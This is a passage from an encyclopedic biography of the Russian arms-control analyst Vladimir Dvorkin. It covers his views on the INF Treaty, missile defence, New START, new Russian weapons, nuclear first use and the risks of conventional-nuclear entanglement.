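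Dvorkin was right about the treaty's rules, but the suspicion about the Rubezh had some basis. In November 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said that its design was based on the Rubezh. His answer also did not settle the wider dispute, because the formal American accusation of July 2014 concerned a ground-launched cruise missile, which the United States later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

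In October 2018, as Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, Dvorkin published a four-page article in IMEMO's journal on how to save it. In a 2019 paper, he argued that the treaty was worth saving because neither side's alleged violations were serious enough to weaken the other's nuclear deterrent, and Russia did not need the banned missiles. He also rejected the popular idea of a wider treaty that would include China and other countries, since such missiles make up most of those countries' arsenals and they would have no reason to give them up.

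Alexey Arbatov, who headed Dvorkin's center at IMEMO, gave one reason to regret losing the treaty even if the violations hardly mattered. In *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty* (2018), he explained that new American missiles might go to Poland, Romania or the Baltic states, much closer to Moscow than the Pershing IIs had been. He proposed that American inspectors visit 9M729 units at short notice and judge the missile's range from the length of its launch tube. Russian inspectors would check the launchers in Romania in the same way. The proposal was practical enough, but he expected fierce resistance in Russia and knew that the host countries would be reluctant to let Russian inspectors in.

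Many Russian specialists did not share their alarm. Sergei Karaganov, a prominent foreign policy scholar, wrote in December 2018 that the American withdrawal could even be useful if it woke people from "strategic parasitism", his term for taking peace for granted. That month the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance, but Russia continued to deny any violation. Both governments announced in February 2019 that they were abandoning the treaty, and it ended on 2 August.

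## Public analysis at IMEMO and the Carnegie Moscow Center

Since retiring, Dvorkin has mainly argued that Russia's strategic nuclear forces are much less vulnerable than its leaders claim. He says American missile defences cannot stop them and conventional weapons cannot destroy them. He therefore believes Russia can accept deeper arms cuts and build fewer new weapons, and that it does not need to plan to launch its missiles within minutes of a warning.

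Dvorkin has done much of this work with Arbatov. They wrote *Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (2006), and Strelets lists a joint study of Russian military reform from 2013. They and their colleague Sergei Oznobishchev also edited IMEMO booklets on whether Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan might accept limits on their nuclear weapons. Dvorkin, as the engineer, presumably supplied much of the technical argument, but readers cannot tell who wrote which part.

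Dvorkin has also met foreign experts unofficially for many years, through the Luxembourg Forum and through IMEMO's work with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In *There's No Threat of a New Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dvorkin and Lipsky, 2015), an interview with the Moscow newspaper Novaya Gazeta, he recalled teaching a seminar at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the mid-1990s. He said that when he suggested Russia and the United States could have the kind of nuclear relationship Washington had with Britain and France, the Americans jumped up and shouted that they did not want the kind they had with France.

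In a PIR Center journal, Dvorkin (2012) complained that calls to abolish nuclear weapons had become so popular that "theology" had displaced properly worked-out programmes. He listed the Luxembourg Forum among the organisations making such calls.

### Missile defence

Moscow has consistently held that American missile defences, combined with conventional strikes, threaten its nuclear deterrent, according to PIR Center's *Hard but Necessary. Upholding Four Principles of Strategic Stability* (2023). Dvorkin, Arbatov and Petr Topychkanov, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Moscow Center, describe the reasoning in the chapter "Entanglement as a New Security Threat" (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). In this scenario, American conventional missiles would first destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces on the ground. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, said in 2013 that they could destroy 90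 per cent within hours. American interceptors would then shoot down the remaining 50 or 60 missiles. By Russian estimates in 2017, the United States and its allies had more than 300 interceptors and would have over 1,000 by 2020.

Dvorkin rejects both parts of this scenario. He told Novaya Gazeta that no missile defence can protect a country from hundreds of missiles, and that it has a high chance of success only against a single launch or a group of three to five. Russian missiles also carry devices to help them get past interceptors. In 2019, Dvorkin pointed out that Putin had told officers in 2015 that Russia's new ICBMs could overcome the most advanced defences. If so, Moscow seems to have little reason to worry so much about those defences.

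But his figures don't cover the range between five missiles and hundreds, which includes the 50 or 60 that survive in the official scenario. His case therefore depends largely on the first attack failing. Here he relies on three Russian military specialists, who calculated in 2015 how many cruise missiles an attacker would need to destroy the roughly 90 missile silos at Tatishchevo. If half the cruise missiles land within 8 metres of the aim point, the attacker needs 35 to be 95 per cent sure of hitting one silo, and 3,150 for the whole area. If half land within 5 metres, 14 per silo are enough.

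The result depends heavily on accuracy. At 14 per silo, the attacker would need only 1,260 missiles for Tatishchevo, and the chapter cites unconfirmed reports that the United States could have about 6,300 Tomahawk cruise missiles by 2020. Numbers alone would not rule out such an attack, but Dvorkin and his co-authors give other, stronger reasons against it. Many missile bases lie beyond the range of cruise missiles fired from the sea, and missiles from different places would arrive at different times. Russia would notice the preparations and could fire back before it lost all its silos.

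Dvorkin's argument does not answer a more careful version of the official objection. Some Russian strategists want to respond to a large conventional attack with a few nuclear missiles, hoping to frighten the United States into negotiating. By Dvorkin's own estimate, American defences might well stop a few missiles, so Russia would lose this option. He and his co-authors consider such limited strikes extremely dangerous, because nobody could count on a limited reply, and they think Russia should not want the option.

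Dvorkin would prefer Russia and the United States to build missile defences together. He said in 2015 that countries that do this are in effect allies, so cooperation would let them move beyond mutual deterrence, which he called absurd. He could point to eight joint command exercises that Russian officers had held over sixteen years with the Americans and later other NATO members, in which they assessed threats and simulated interceptions. At the last one, in Germany, the officers agreed to move on to full-scale training, but then Russia and NATO broke off contact.

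The exercises suggest that officers could have made cooperation work. The political problem was much harder, because each government would have had to trust the other with part of its own defence before cooperation had built that trust. Russia has since moved further from the idea. In May 2026 Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, again listed American missile defence and space interceptors among their shared concerns (Liang 2026, *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*).

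### NATO, Ukraine and New START

In April 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, Dvorkin told Novaya Gazeta that he saw no threat to Russia from NATO's expansion. The government was telling Russians that its actions in Ukraine were a necessary response to that threat. Dvorkin could not conceive of NATO attacking a nuclear-armed country, and he thought neither Crimea nor the fighting in south-eastern Ukraine had made any difference to Russia's military security. He blamed the alarm on "mutual psychosis" and said that generals and arms manufacturers on both sides stood to gain from it.

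His main forecast, that the conflict would not lead to a direct clash between Russia and NATO, has held even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He also warned that the fighting could escalate if the Minsk ceasefire agreement failed, with more Russian support for the separatists and more bloodshed in the south-east, but he did not foresee an attack on the whole country.

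Dvorkin thought sanctions and isolation would deter Russia's leaders from moving against the Baltic states. When the interviewer, Andrei Lipsky, objected that the events in Ukraine had also seemed inconceivable a year earlier, Dvorkin agreed. The 2022 invasion weakened his argument, because the prospect of much heavier sanctions did not stop Russia's leaders. He also dismissed possible NATO membership for Finland and Sweden as "still just talk", but Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024.

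Dvorkin was especially confident about New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. He said it would "remain in effect for a long time". The treaty allowed up to eighteen inspections a year on each side and required regular exchanges of data, and this openness was his main reason for ruling out another Cuban missile crisis.

The treaty lasted almost eleven more years, but the openness ended sooner. According to HCSS (2024), a Dutch research centre, Moscow and Washington extended the treaty in 2021, and Putin suspended Russia's participation two years later. It expired in February 2026. Devyatkin (2026) writes that both countries kept to the limits even without verification. According to Liang, however, the US State Department judged that Russia had "likely exceeded" them at the end of 2025, though not on a large scale.

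Dvorkin had predicted this kind of uncertainty in 2019. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot easily tell how many warheads a missile carries. An American Trident II typically carried four or five under the treaty and could perhaps carry twelve. He calculated that the United States could more than double its strategic warheads by filling its existing missiles. Without inspections, he argued, each side would overestimate the other and build more weapons.

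Dvorkin wanted Russia and the United States to cut their arsenals further, to between 1,000 and 1,200 warheads each. Putin had said in 2012 that all nuclear powers should take part in future reductions, since otherwise the two countries would go on disarming while others built up. Dvorkin called the prospect of a treaty among all the nuclear powers "all but illusory". The other countries refused to join until the two largest arsenals had shrunk to the size of theirs, and verification would have been far more complicated. Putin's demand was understandable, but in practice it meant no further cuts.

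### Choosing weapons

In the 2015 interview, Dvorkin also complained that nobody competent at the top now examined proposals for new weapons. He said the Defence Ministry and the arms industry had clever lobbyists and could send their requests straight to the president. Some of the ministry's technical requirements, he said, had violated the laws of physics. He recalled that in Soviet times, officials responsible for the arms industry had screened such requests and sometimes fought the defence minister, Ustinov, over them.

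This is a generous picture of a system that produced surplus missiles and the Pioneer, though Dvorkin admitted that Soviet officials did not always succeed. His complaint about the present does not depend on the comparison with the Soviet system. For example, Dvorkin (2015) wrote in *Nuclear Weapons in Russia's Amended Military Doctrine* that Russia had decided, in the middle of an economic crisis, to have at least five types of ICBM, while the United States had one.

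Russia had a relatively good reason to develop one new ICBM, the Sarmat. This heavy missile is meant to replace the Voevoda, which a Ukrainian design bureau had developed. Dvorkin explained in the interview that by 2015 the bureau no longer had permission to help extend the Voevoda's service life. In *Clear the Nuclear Landscape of Impediments to Weapons Control* (Dvorkin, 2021), he did not object to the Sarmat and noted that it fitted within New START.

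The Sarmat has a poor test record. It completed its first flight test in April 2022 and failed another in February 2023. *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that the missile exploded at its launch site in September 2024, although Russian officials had claimed it was already on combat duty. Another test failed in November 2025. The second confirmed success came on 12 May 2026, and Russia plans to deploy the first regiment by the end of the year. Before the May test, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that deploying thirty launchers could take about ten years.

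Dvorkin also complained in the interview that Russia had lost much of its technical expertise. The failures fit that complaint better than the one about screening, because a competent review might well have approved a replacement for the Voevoda.

He has been much more critical of two other new weapons, Poseidon and Burevestnik. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, and Russia planned to put 32 of them on four submarines. Dvorkin saw no war in which it would be useful. He argued that neither side would deliberately start a large conventional war, and that in a nuclear war Russia's existing missiles would already guarantee retaliation. In his view, Poseidon would make sense only if the United States built a shield that could stop all of Russia's missiles and bombers. He argued that this would take decades and that Poseidon would be obsolete by then.

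Dvorkin proposed freezing Poseidon if it stood in the way of a new treaty. He thought Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, was also unnecessary and probably unreliable. The government did not take this advice, and Putin announced tests of both weapons in October 2025. Moscow's continuing concern about American space interceptors helps explain this decision, but it does not show that either weapon can do anything Russia's other missiles can't.

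### Nuclear first use and launch on warning

Dvorkin's position on using nuclear weapons first has shifted. Russian doctrine allowed first use if a conventional attack threatened the state's existence, and in January 2015 he called that right "quite justifiable". He argued that NATO had reserved the same right when the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces, and that the West was now stronger.

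By December 2021 Dvorkin was looking for a way for Russia to give up the option of using nuclear weapons first. He proposed that the nuclear powers stop putting nuclear warheads on cruise missiles, which he thought contributed almost nothing to nuclear deterrence. If Russia fired them before its faster ballistic missiles, it would give away a surprise attack, and if it fired them at the same time or later, they would arrive after the main nuclear explosions. But he considered them very effective with conventional warheads. Russia's doctrine already included non-nuclear deterrence, so he saw the change as a strong argument for giving up first use. In 2015 he had estimated that Russia was ten to fifteen years behind the United States in precision weapons, and he did not explain how it would make up for this weakness.

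Strelets also credits Dvorkin with a detailed step-by-step plan from the early 2020s for abandoning the doctrine of a first nuclear strike, but describes none of the steps and cites only Wikipedia. The 2021 paper also proposes moving in stages, with confidence-building measures first and a verified treaty later, but it is mainly about cruise missiles and mentions first use only briefly.

Strelets predicted that the Kremlin would not accept the plan in the foreseeable future, and Russia has since moved in the opposite direction. In November 2024 it widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons, after a debate among Russian experts and politicians that Arbatov, in RIAC's *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*, calls unprecedented. On the other side of that debate, Trenin, Avakyants and Karaganov (2024) argue in *From Restraining to Deterring* that Russia's existing deterrence does not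 protect it. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Western countries from arming Ukraine, but Dvorkin applies a lower standard than these three do and considers deterrence successful if nobody launches a nuclear attack on Russia.

It is not clear from the published record whether Dvorkin supported or opposed the invasion of Ukraine. According to Strelets, Dvorkin is sure that Russia and NATO will one day return to strategic partnership, which most Russians do not believe. Strelets cites an online video whose title begins "Vladimir Dvorkin on the war with Ukraine", but does not date it or quote from it.

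Dvorkin has been more consistent about launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, published in March 2015, he asked the Russian and American presidents to give it up together. A leader would have only minutes to decide, and a false alarm would be most dangerous in a political crisis like the one then under way. Neither country could verify the promise at first, but later they could lower their missiles' readiness in stages and let each other check. Neither would lose its deterrent, he argued, because enough weapons would survive an attack.

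In 2019 Dvorkin wrote that launch on warning was no longer relevant for protecting Russia's ICBMs, since most of the mobile ones would survive a first strike. But in a chapter written two years earlier, he, Arbatov and Topychkanov described firing under attack as Russia's main plan for a large nuclear war, because most of the force's strength lies in silo-based missiles with several warheads each. They also listed the light shelters for mobile missiles among the easier targets, and the missiles need time to leave them. Dvorkin may still be right, since submarines at sea could also retaliate, but Russia would have to be willing to lose many of its silo-based missiles before it fired.

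### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

The same chapter explains how a war could become nuclear without anyone planning it. It is the Russian contribution to *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), which also includes Chinese and American views. "Entanglement" means that conventional and nuclear forces are so closely connected that an attack on one can threaten the other.

In a local war between Russia and NATO, a NATO attack on ordinary warships at a naval base could also destroy some of Russia's missile submarines, because Russia keeps both at the same bases, mostly to save money and simplify administration. Bombers cause a similar problem because the same aircraft can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. Russia might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and might respond by using some of its own nuclear weapons early.

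Attacks on satellites are another risk. Some communications satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which makes them tempting targets even in a local war. Early-warning satellites use similar high orbits, so an attacker could hit one by mistake. Because Russia had only two modern early-warning satellites in 2017, it might take the loss of one as the start of a nuclear attack.

The paper also raised concerns about hypersonic gliders, which are launched by rocket and then fly through the upper atmosphere at great speed. Radars can track a ballistic missile ten to fifteen minutes before impact, but might detect a glider only three or four minutes before. Russia would then have to decide whether to launch its ICBMs based on satellite warnings alone, which would make a war started by a false alarm more likely.

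Many Russian officers expected a war in which the West would attack from the air for days or weeks without using nuclear weapons. The government assigned about a fifth of the armament programme it announced in 2011, some 3.4 trillion roubles, to defence against such attacks. Dvorkin and his co-authors thought the idea badly confused. They argued that these defences could not stop the missiles in a nuclear war, and that a conventional war would probably turn nuclear if nuclear forces were attacked. They suspected that the armed forces and the arms industry liked the idea partly because it gave them a powerful opponent again and justified large budgets.

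The argument also suggests that Dvorkin's reassurances may not be enough. Even if the United States cannot disarm Russia with conventional weapons, Russian leaders may use nuclear weapons early if they believe it can. The authors proposed measures to calm those fears, including treaty limits on gliders, advance notice when ships and aircraft with cruise missiles moved closer to Russia, and limits on testing anti-satellite weapons.

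Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed strategic bombers at their airfields in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This counts against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces will quickly lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the chapter is about a war with NATO, in which Moscow would have much more reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow such attacks.
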